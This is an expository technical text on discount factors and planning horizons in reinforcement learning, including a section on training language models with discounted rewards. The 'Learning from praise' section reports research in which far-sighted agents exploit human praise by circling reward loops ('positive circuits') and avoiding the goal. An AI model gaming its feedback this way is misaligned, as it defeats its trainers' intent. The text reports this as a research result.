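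Ramsey's society has the same opportunity to save but doesn't put off all enjoyment for ever, because each extra pound adds less enjoyment as people become richer. A charity would also have a reason to spend if it had to close by a fixed date or if the need for water were greater now than later. The charity should account for these reasons when it estimates how much good the water will do, and they may change from year to year in ways a constant discount factor wouldn't reflect.

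## Why inaccurate models favour shorter planning horizons

An agent usually makes forecasts with a model estimated from limited data. Errors in such a model tend to matter more the further ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares about the long run can therefore do better, by its own standard, if it plans over a shorter horizon.

For example, suppose an agent has to buy one of two machines. Machine A earns 1.2 an hour and machine B earns 1. Both have a 2 per cent chance of failing permanently at the end of each hour, so A is better. The agent knows what the machines earn but has to estimate their failure rates from 50 hours of records for each type. Its objective is the discounted sum with γ = 0.99. Suppose the records happen to show one failure for A and none for B.

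| | Estimated value with γ = 0.99 | Estimated value with γ = 0.9 | True value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 40.3 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Machine B | 100 | 10.0 | 33.6 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent buys B and loses 6.7 by its own objective, whereas with γ = 0.9 it buys A. The same error in the failure rate triples B's estimated value when γ is 0.99 but raises it by only 18 per cent when γ is 0.9. On average over all the records the agent might have received, it buys the wrong machine 35 per cent of the time with γ = 0.99, 13 per cent with 0.9 and 4 per cent with 0.8.

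The agent in this example has two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is used to measure how well a policy does, and the algorithm uses the planning discount factor to search for a policy. A low planning discount factor helps here because the machine that earns more now is also better in the long run. Cleaning the pump, however, lowers reward now, and as shown earlier, an agent that plans with γ = 0.9 leaves it clogged even with a perfect model.

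### A bound on the loss

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed this trade-off. In their setup, the agent observes n random next states for every combination of state and action, and uses the observed frequencies as its transition probabilities. It finds the best policy for this estimated model with a planning discount factor γ, then follows that policy in the real environment. The planning loss is how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, in the worst starting state, when the evaluation discount factor γₑ scores both. With probability at least 1 − δ,

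planning loss ≤ Rmax × (γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × √[ ln(2 × S × A × N / δ) / (2n) ]

Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and the agent knows the reward for every action. There are S states and A actions. N is the number of candidate policies, meaning those that would be optimal with the planning γ under at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term, the bias, equals Rmax times the difference between 1/(1 − γₑ) and 1/(1 − γ). This is the most that a policy's value can change when γ replaces γₑ. The bias is zero when the two discount factors are equal and grows as the planning γ falls.

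The second term comes from estimation error and grows with γ. It has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the values of possible next states can differ by that much, so an error in their probabilities can have an effect of that size. It has a second because the error recurs at every later step. N also increases with γ. The whole term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with more data.

The number of candidate policies matters because the agent picks the one that looks best in its model. Every policy's estimated value contains some error, so a poor policy is more likely to look best by luck when there are more candidates, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

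When γ = 0, next states don't matter, so the only candidate is the policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a candidate. For example, a policy that is optimal with γ = 0.9 in some environment is also optimal with γ = 0.99 in a slower version, where at each step the state stays the same with probability 10/11 and otherwise changes as before. This is because every policy's value in the slower version with γ = 0.99 is exactly ten times its value in the original with γ = 0.9. For γ close enough to 1, at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies for S states and A actions are candidates, provided that some states offer a higher maximum reward than others. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

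The pump example shows the same effect on a small scale. Even if a cleaned pump never clogged again, cleaning would be worthwhile only if γ were above 6/7, or about 0.857. An agent that plans with a lower γ will therefore not clean, whatever data it has, while one that plans with a higher γ bases its choice on an estimated clogging rate, which may be wrong.

The table evaluates the bound for ten states, two actions, rewards from 0 to 1, γₑ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and N at its maximum of 1,024. With these values, no policy can lose more than 100.

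| Samples of each state–action pair | Planning γ with the lowest bound | 1/(1 − γ), in steps | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 3 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 10 | 95.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.967 | 30 | 84.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 96 | 52.1 |

The best planning horizon grows with the square root of the amount of data until it reaches the evaluation horizon. But the bound guarantees very little, even with far more data than most agents have. It explains why an intermediate γ can be best, but it is no use for choosing one.

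### How the best planning γ moved with more data

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, using an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. For each problem they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, with 1,000 data sets of each size. Each trajectory was ten steps of random behaviour, so even the largest data sets had only about 25 samples per state–action pair. They then tried planning discount factors from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, as well as 0.99.

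The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and within almost every individual problem. The average stayed roughly between 0.4 and 0.65. A γ of 0.65 gives a time scale of about three steps, compared with 100 steps for the objective. In a related test, the policy's score in the estimated model kept improving as γ rose, while its score in the real environment improved and then got worse, as one would expect from overfitting.

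These random problems suit short-sighted planning. Each action moves the agent at random to one of five possible next states, out of ten in total, so the effect of one choice fades within a few steps. In problems where a choice has lasting effects, as with the pump, the best planning γ would be higher.

A short horizon can help even when the agent has an exact model, if the model is too large to search completely. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, an algorithm that simulates many possible futures from the present state, on a benchmark called RockSample. Episodes last hundreds of steps, but the best search depth was below 20, and it increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. The agent's errors here come from running too few simulations, so more computing power reduces them, as more data would reduce the errors of a learned model.

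The first term of the bound does not depend on how much the agent's actions affect its environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, built on this to bound the loss with an estimated model. One of the properties is action variation, the largest total change in next-state probabilities that switching actions can cause, which ranges from 0 to 2. If it is 0, as when a recommendation has no effect on which customers arrive later, planning with γ = 0 loses nothing. For a clogged pump it is 2, because cleaning always clears the pump and waiting never does.

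Lefebvre and Durand also extend their analysis to agents that observe only part of the state and must infer the rest from their history. They conclude that a shorter planning horizon may be especially helpful for these agents. Most practical problems are partially observed, so the case for a reduced planning γ may be stronger in practice than in fully observed test problems.

### Discounting as regularisation

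In statistics, regularisation means restricting or penalising a model so that it fits the noise in its data less closely. A low planning γ has a similar effect, and it can help even when data is plentiful. *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer, 2008) gives an example from Tetris. The objective is the total number of lines removed, so the natural discount factor is 1. The paper's program, which approximated the value of each position from a few standard features of the board, removed about 4,000 lines a game with γ = 1 and just over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

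Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error, from using the wrong γ, and an approximation error, from representing values imperfectly. Under the standard bounds, lowering γ can reduce the approximation error by more than it increases the discount error. But they also show that these bounds can overstate the true error about a thousandfold when γ = 0.999, so they looked for another explanation. In Tetris, a player needs 2.5 pieces on average to remove a line, because each piece has four squares and a line has ten. Rewards are occasional, while approximation errors affect every step, so lowering γ removes many errors for each reward it removes. This explanation is plausible, but it still relies on bounds and doesn't predict the best γ of about 0.86.

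Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison with regularisation exact for temporal-difference learning, a method that updates the value of each state from the estimated value of the next. After a reward r and a move from state s to s′, the agent changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

With a little algebra, this equals

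(γ/γₑ) × [ (γₑ/γ) × r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ) × V(s) ]

The expression in brackets is an ordinary update with the evaluation discount factor γₑ, except that rewards are slightly larger and an extra term pulls V(s) towards zero. A penalty on the square of V(s) would produce the same pull. If γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, rewards are 10 per cent larger and the extra term is −0.1 × V(s).

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 gives the same policy as keeping γ = 0.99 and assuming that one step in eleven leads to a random state. The random jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It only reduces the weight on the agent's predictions about the future, from 0.99 to 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9.

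Lowering γ should help less when the data is uneven, because it reduces the weight on future rewards by the same factor for every action, whether the agent has tried it a thousand times or once. Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ was less useful when the data covered some states much more than others. In temporal-difference learning, the agent applies the penalty from a lower γ each time it updates a state, so states that rarely appear in the data receive little of the penalty even though they need it most, and states that never appear receive none.

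In tests on small grid worlds with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, lowering γ also helped less when the process generating the data mixed quickly, meaning that its state soon stopped depending on where it started. A short record of such a process represents the whole environment fairly well, so there is less error to suppress. A conventional penalty on the size of the model's parameters did about as well in these tests as a lower γ.

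Amit and colleagues then trained neural networks to control simulated robots, scoring them by undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, values of γ around 0.99 were best, and with less experience the best values were generally lower. The results varied a lot between robots, and sometimes the conventional penalty did better. They advise searching for a good γ for each task and amount of data.

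### When the agent learns without a model

Many agents estimate values directly from the rewards they receive, without building a model. A long horizon makes this harder in two ways.

Returns become noisier as γ increases. If each reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted return has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 when γ = 0.9, 7.1 when γ = 0.99 and 22 when γ = 0.999. Detecting a given difference between two actions therefore takes about ten times as many returns with γ = 0.999 as with γ = 0.99.

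The difference between actions also becomes small compared with their values. For a clogged pump, the agent can clean now or wait for an hour and then clean:

| γ | Value of cleaning now | Value of cleaning in an hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 130.57 | 130.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 1,357.85 | 1,357.49 | 0.36 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the values of the two actions ten times larger but hardly changes the difference between them. A neural network that is accurate to one part in a thousand could choose reliably between the actions with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0.999 its errors could be several times larger than the difference. Subtracting the average reward, as described earlier, removes most of the value that the two actions share, but it doesn't remove the noise.

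*Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) points to both problems. Researchers commonly train simulated robots with γ = 0.99, a time scale of 100 steps, and then score them by their total reward over 1,000 steps. Raising γ to 0.999, which would match the two time scales, generally made performance worse when Tang and colleagues tried it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

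They instead estimated values with the lower discount factor and used them to approximate values with a higher one, γ′. The two are related by

V′(s₀) = V(s₀) + (γ′ − γ) × expected value of [ V(s₁) + γ′V(s₂) + γ′²V(s₃) + … ]

where V uses γ, V′ uses γ′, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent visits. A long-horizon value is therefore a weighted sum of short-horizon values along the way. Computing the full sum would bring the noise back, so Tang and colleagues used only a partial correction, which improved on both 0.99 and 0.999 in most of their tests. The correction worked best with a weight of just 1 per cent, so the method needs careful tuning.

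### Discounting the value estimate but not the policy update

PPO is an actor-critic algorithm. The critic estimates values, and the actor is the policy, which the algorithm adjusts towards actions with high estimated values. In theory, an algorithm that maximises a discounted return should discount future rewards by γ in the critic and weight the actor's update for step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the update for step 500 would have a weight of less than 0.01, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. Most programmers leave out this weight but keep γ in the critic.

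Tang and colleagues show that, for tasks that end in a terminal state, the resulting update is part of the gradient of the undiscounted sum. It isn't the gradient of the discounted objective. By the formula above, changing the policy affects the long-horizon value by changing both which states the agent visits and the short-horizon values of those states. The usual update accounts only for the change in short-horizon values. This makes it a reasonable shortcut for maximising the undiscounted total, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

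Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested whether discounting only in the critic improves performance. They trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps and measured performance by undiscounted reward. They left the actor's updates undiscounted and gave the critic discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best factor was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually reduced performance.

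Lower variance was only part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise by letting the critic average over several possible next states instead of relying on one. With a critic discount factor of 0.99, the extra samples did almost no harm. With a factor of 1, they substantially reduced performance in four of the six tasks. More samples should help if the critic's values are accurate, so this suggests the undiscounted critic was worse at judging states it hadn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a long horizon also makes it harder for a neural network to learn a useful internal representation of states.

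Leaving out the actor's discount can also hurt performance when the true objective is discounted. Zhang and colleagues built tasks in which the rewards change sign after a certain step, so good behaviour late in an episode is the opposite of good behaviour early on. On these tasks, the algorithm that used γ in both the actor and the critic did better.

### Choosing and changing the planning horizon

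A designer can't calculate the best planning γ directly, because that would require the true model. Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation. The designer estimates a model from two thirds of the data, finds the best policy for each candidate γ, and scores these policies with γₑ in a model estimated from the remaining third. After repeating this with each third held out, the designer picks the γ with the best average score. In their random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. However, the scores can be biased, because the model used to score the policies is also estimated from little data.

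Another option is to start with a low γ and raise it as the agent learns. Amit and colleagues trace such schedules back to 1997 and mention that OpenAI used one for OpenAI Five, its 2018 system for playing the video game Dota 2. The horizon can also vary with the agent's state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), the agent learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and looks further ahead where the model is more reliable. This avoids some of the unnecessary shortening that comes from using a single γ in every state.

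Recent work on learned models finds the same trade-off in how many steps an agent plans ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a learned model on four simulated control tasks, where the best planning horizons were 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the standard setting of 6, even though planning took over three times as long. The agent replans after every real observation, so it never has to follow a long plan to the end.

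*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) distinguishes between two planning horizons. The first is how far ahead a battery operator with perfect forecasts would need to look before more information stopped adding profit. The second is the best horizon when forecasts are uncertain. The first depends on the battery and the prices, and better forecasts would not change it.

A model that predicts the next step more accurately doesn't always support a longer horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. The planner may have relied on its sharper predictions and committed to extreme actions. The study can't establish the cause, because it compared only three versions and they also differed in how much history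 they used. Still, the result is a reason to test long-range planning directly before lengthening the horizon.

### Why the evaluation discount factor should stay the same

The researchers fixed the objective before running the experiments that favoured a lower γ. Jiang and colleagues scored every policy with γ = 0.99, Petrik and Scherrer counted all the lines removed, and Zhang and colleagues added up reward over the whole episode. A lower planning γ was better because it produced more long-run reward by these measures, so the results are not a reason to care less about long-run reward.

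Lowering the evaluation discount factor instead would make the short-sightedness permanent. Suppose the pump's agent plans with γ = 0.9 because it has little data, but its evaluation discount factor is 0.99. Once it has a good estimate of how often the pump clogs, it can raise its planning γ and start cleaning. If its evaluation discount factor were 0.9, leaving the pump clogged would be the right policy however much data it had.

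A low planning γ becomes less useful as the estimates improve. With 5,000 hours of records for each machine instead of 50, the agent that plans with γ = 0.99 would buy the wrong one only about 3 per cent of the time. More data isn't always enough, though. The Tetris program did badly with γ = 1 because a few features of the board can't represent the value of every position, so it would need a better approximation to plan well over a long horizon.

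A low planning γ is also a crude way to allow for unreliable forecasts, because it reduces the weight on every distant reward, even those the agent can predict as well as near ones. A planner that could identify which forecasts were reliable would have less need to discount.

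## How the horizon changes what an agent chooses

Raising the evaluation discount factor can change an agent's choices even if its model is perfect. Whether the agent becomes more willing to take an action depends on when the losses and gains arrive.

### Investment, exploration and search

In the simplest kind of investment, the agent pays c now and receives b at every later step. The later rewards are worth γb/(1 − γ), so the agent invests if

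γb/(1 − γ) > c, which means γ > c/(b + c)

If an agent must give up 10 units of reward now to gain 1 on every later step, the investment is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.91. If it must give up 100, γ must be above about 0.99. An agent that would invest at one value of γ would also invest at any higher value. The robot described earlier follows the same pattern when it switches from the printer loop to the longer mail loop as γ rises.

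An agent that explores gives up some reward now for information that can increase its later rewards. In the earlier slot-machine example, one trial loses 0.45 of reward on average and adds 0.025 to every later reward, so by the same formula, exploring is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.947.

Patience also makes an agent hold out for better offers. Suppose a seller receives one offer per step, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and must accept or reject it before the next one arrives. Let z be the value of waiting. The seller should accept any offer above z, and z is γ times the average of whichever is larger, the next offer or z itself:

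z = γ(1 + z²)/2

| γ | Lowest acceptable offer | Average number of offers before a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 7.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 23 |

With γ = 1, the equation gives z = 1, so the seller turns down every offer. A small cost of waiting prevents this. If each rejection costs 0.01, the seller accepts anything above 0.86 and sells after about seven offers.

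### Projects that patient agents reject

If a project brings a gain first and a loss later, a more patient agent, with a higher discount factor γ, is less willing to accept it. For example, suppose a project gives a reward of 10 now and a loss of 15 ten steps later. The agent accepts if 10 > 15γ¹⁰, or when γ is below (2/3)^(1/10), about 0.96. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 5.2 and the agent accepts. With γ = 0.99, it is 13.6 and the agent refuses.

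Some projects appeal only to agents with intermediate patience. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open, earns 230 one step later and costs 132 to clean up one step after that. Its value is

−100 + 230γ − 132γ²

which is positive only when γ is between 0.833 and 0.909. A less patient owner gives too little weight to the earnings, and a more patient one gives too much weight to the clean-up. So knowing that one agent is more patient than another isn't enough to predict which of them will open the mine.

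### When patience means carrying on for longer

If the owner could abandon the mine before the clean-up, the case would be simpler, because the mine would be worth opening at any γ above 100/230, or about 0.43. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) shows that this freedom to stop is the main condition for patience to have a predictable effect.

In Quah and Strulovici's basic problem, a project produces gains and losses over time, and the agent can stop it at any moment. Stopping may bring a final payment, which can be random but never negative. They prove that a more patient agent never stops earlier than a less patient one and values the project at least as highly. Arrow and Levhari had proved a version without randomness in 1969.

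An agent that can stop at any time continues only if it expects the rest of the project to be worth at least as much as stopping. It therefore accepts losses only when it expects later gains to outweigh them, and a more patient agent gives those gains more weight. Suppose the rewards are 2, −5 and 6, and the discount factor is γ. Every agent takes the 2, but it continues through the loss only if 6γ is greater than 5, which requires γ above 0.83. If the agent instead had to commit in advance to both of the first two steps or neither, only a less patient agent would go ahead, because 2 − 5γ is positive only when γ is below 0.4.

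The final payment can't be negative because a more patient agent might then stop earlier to avoid a growing bill. For example, a factory could close now and pay 10 to clean up its pollution, or earn 1 more now and pay 12 at the next step. Waiting is better only if 1 − 12γ is greater than −10, which means the discount factor γ is below about 0.92. Quah and Strulovici credit this kind of case to Amartya Sen, who pointed out that a more patient agent may stop polluting earlier.

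Their definition of patience also covers weights that aren't geometric. One agent is more patient than another if the ratio of its weight to the other's never falls as the delay grows. Some pairs of agents can't be ranked this way. For example, the hyperbolic weight with κ = 0.2 falls relative to the geometric weight with γ = 0.9 for roughly the first five steps and then rises, so which agent is more willing to wait depends on the dates of the rewards.

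The theorem applies to searches in which the agent learns about the market as it goes, the cost of searching changes, or old offers remain open. It also applies to exploration. If an agent has one familiar slot machine and several unknown ones whose payoffs are independent, a more patient agent experiments longer with each unknown machine.

An agent that can also influence the rewards along the way may finish sooner when it is more patient. In an example from Quah and Strulovici, an agent moves along a line from position 0 at speed 1 or 2. Before position 1, it receives 1 per unit of time at the slow speed and −0.01 at the fast speed. Between positions 1 and 10, it receives a large reward M per unit of time, so it moves slowly there. It stops at 10 because going further would bring losses.

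A very impatient agent moves slowly at first to collect the small reward. If M = 100, an agent with γ = 0.9 per unit of time hurries to the large reward and finishes after 9.5 units of time instead of 10. An agent with γ = 1 would also move slowly, because it loses nothing by collecting the large reward later. Raising γ therefore first makes the agent finish earlier and then later.

Quah and Strulovici show that the usual pattern holds for a class of problems in which the agent controls a single quantity, such as its wealth, and more of it always means a higher reward. In these problems, a more patient agent pushes the quantity higher and stops later. For instance, shareholders who discount less wait longer before letting a struggling firm go bankrupt.

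### Learning from praise

In all these examples, the rewards measure what the designer wants. But when a person trains an agent with praise and blame, the rewards are feedback on its behaviour, and a far-sighted agent may exploit them.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to reach a goal in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers pressed one key to give a reward of 1 and another to give −1. The program learned to predict the reward for each action in each cell and updated its plan about 40 times per step, so its behaviour was close to optimal for those predictions. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, and training stopped after five successes or 300 steps.

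The study randomly assigned trainers to robots with discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and success fell as γ rose. Judging from the group sizes and significance tests, the robot reached the goal all five times for 10 of 10 trainers with γ = 0, 7 of 8 with γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 with γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 with γ = 1.

Knox and Stone base their explanation on people's tendency to praise more than they blame. In two of their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts, even though some were teaching programs that could barely play Tetris. If a trainer gives the robot more praise than blame along some loop in the maze, the robot can go round the loop forever and keep collecting praise. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. If the robot reaches the goal, the episode ends and it gets no more praise.

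Suppose a robot earns an average of 0.5 per step by circling a loop and 10 for reaching the goal. The loop is worth about 0.5/(1 − γ), so a robot standing next to the goal prefers to keep circling if γ is above 0.95. With γ = 1, no finite reward for reaching the goal would make it stop. A robot with γ = 0 takes the action it predicts will earn the most immediate praise, so the trainer can lead it to the goal one step at a time.

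The reward predictions learned from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Trainers who succeeded with a high γ tended to use more blame relative to praise. One, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, said that only the punishment key worked.

Knox and Stone also reused reward predictions from 19 people who had taught a program to drive a simulated car out of a valley. With γ = 1, all 19 sets of predictions led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. All 19 programs earned more predicted praise per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. These people had trained a program with γ = 0, so their praise may have suited a short-sighted learner. The maze study avoids this problem because each trainer worked with the discount factor being tested.

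### Making the goal a way back to the start

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone tried treating the robot's move from the goal back to the start as an ordinary step instead of the end of an episode. The robot could then receive more praise after reaching the goal, so finishing no longer meant losing future rewards. In a continuing task like this, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so generous praise does less harm.

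With this change, 14 of 20 trainers got the robot to the goal five times when the discount factor γ was 0.9, compared with 19 of 23 when γ was 0.99 and 12 of 23 when γ was 1. The differences between discount factors below 1 were not statistically significant. The lower success rate with γ = 1 is unsurprising, since undiscounted sums of rewards usually don't converge when a task never ends.

The far-sighted robots seemed to learn where the goal was as well as how to get there. After training, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route and tested the robots that had succeeded. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way to the goal. Only 1 of 14 did so with γ = 0.9, and none did with a lower γ. A robot with γ = 0 succeeds in the original maze because the trainer does the planning, so it has learned little that it can use when the route changes.

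The remedy worked less well when the program planned mainly around the robot's current position, as many algorithms have to in larger problems. With γ = 0.99, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made familiar cells look better than distant ones, whose values the program had never updated from zero. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) therefore recommends short-sighted learning for current applications and, for research, far-sighted learning in continuing tasks.

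Knox and Stone also added a pit to the maze, which ended the episode if the robot fell in. With γ = 0.99 and episodes that ended, a program that planned mainly for the area around the robot reached the goal more often than one that planned for the whole maze. They suspect that the first program was less likely to find the positive circuits, in which case it would have done better at the task because it was worse at maximising its objective.

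### Cooperation in repeated games

A longer horizon can also change what an agent does when other agents can reward or punish its behaviour later. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other 0.

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. In an endless game, however, each player can cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Against such an opponent, the two options are worth

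cooperate forever: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)
defect now: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, which means

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Suppose each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives both players a reward of 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and gives 5 to a player who defects while the other cooperates. The other player cooperates until the agent defects, then defects forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.4, the agent's discounted sum of rewards is 5 if it always cooperates and about 5.7 if it always defects, so it defects. With γ = 0.9, the sums are 30 and 14, so it cooperates. The threat of permanent retaliation is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

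A milder threat sustains cooperation only if the player is more patient. If the opponent copies the player's previous move, the player can defect once, then cooperate in the next round to restore cooperation after that. This earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so cooperating throughout is at least as good only if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3.

The folk theorem in game theory is a general result of this kind. If the players could achieve some average payoffs by mixing the outcomes of a single round, and those payoffs give every player more than it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents, then some subgame perfect equilibrium achieves them when γ is close enough to 1. With three or more players, the usual version needs a mild extra condition.

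In this game, each player can guarantee itself 1. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible, but it also allows less attractive results. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other defects in every second round, which gives the first an average of 1.5 and the second an average of 4. The exploited player accepts this because defecting would trigger permanent retaliation and leave it with 1. These strategies form an equilibrium if γ is at least about 0.84. Always defecting is also an equilibrium at every γ, so the theorem doesn't determine which result patient players will reach.

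If both players know which round is the last, cooperation in this game breaks down even without discounting. In the last round, neither player can be punished later, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. The argument depends on each player expecting the other to reason this way, and on the single-round game having only one equilibrium. If that game has two equilibria and one is better for both players, they can punish an early defection by playing the worse one at the end.

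In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who weight all rounds equally and know that there will be exactly 1,000 should defect in every round. Players who face a 50 per cent chance of another round after each one can sustain cooperation, although they expect to play only two rounds. Cooperation in this game depends more on uncertainty about which round will be the last than on the number of rounds the players expect.

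### Why language models often train with γ = 1

When developers train a language model to solve maths problems, an episode is usually one response. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A verifier program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* that without discounting (γ = 1), the expected return equals the probability of a correct answer.

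Discounting can make an agent prefer a quick option to a slower one that is more likely to succeed. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward of 1 for a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would be discounted to about 0.00004.

But γ = 1 gives the model no reason to be brief, and long responses cost time and computing power. Ayoub and colleagues therefore use a discount factor slightly below 1. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct responses, the discounted score is approximately

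p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell optimal policy, meaning one that stays optimal as γ approaches 1, has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average. Discounting is used here to create this preference for earlier rewards, which is an unwanted side effect of Blackwell optimality when the objective is undiscounted.

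The proof shows that for any problem with a reliable verifier, a length limit and a finite set of policies, some γ below 1 is high enough to preserve accuracy. A designer who picks γ too low still sacrifices accuracy. For example, with γ = 0.9999 and an accuracy of 90 per cent, cutting 100 tokens from the average correct response raises the score by about 0.009, so maximising the score would mean making that cut even if accuracy fell by almost a percentage point. The guarantee also doesn't limit the length of wrong answers, because their reward of 0 stays at 0 when discounted.

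### Shorter reasoning with similar accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. They didn't discount the separate reward for correct formatting or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the verifier needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

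They also kept each update close to a recent version of the model, because a model trained to be brief can quickly learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They set γ as low as they could without reducing accuracy in training. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on three harder tests.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without and with discounting | Average length in tokens without and with discounting | Reduction in length |
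|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1%, 91.1% | 218, 170 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9%, 81.1% | 125, 109 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8%, 64.6% | 491, 385 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5%, 24.8% | 328, 258 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0%, 19.3% | 1,264, 800 | 37% |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9%, 35.7% | 1,060, 708 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0%, 10.7% | 891, 700 | 22% |
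| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1%, 34.8% | 798, 684 | 14% |

The GSM8K and MATH results are the most convincing because they average over three training runs per model and ten evaluations per run. Responses became 13 to 22 per cent shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 is only one or two problems out of 30, so it is weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning.

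In a separate test with a smaller model, lowering γ further kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. All the models were small by current standards, and their responses averaged at most about 1,300 tokens. The same γ would penalize a model that reasons for 100,000 tokens much more heavily, so the designer would have to choose a new value.

### The time preferences that language models express

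Researchers also ask language models to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a 27-question survey designed for people and fitted hyperbolic weights to the answers. With delays measured in days, they report values of κ below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a typical person and at least $87 to the models.

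But these low rates may not reflect a stable preference. Asking the models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A consistent chooser should wait more often as the extra payment rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern, so a single discount rate would describe their answers poorly.

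Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models take a deadline into account. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline of one to five years, which only the earlier payment could meet. The 4-billion-parameter model they studied most closely still chose the later payment about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, and the size of the later payment made almost no difference.

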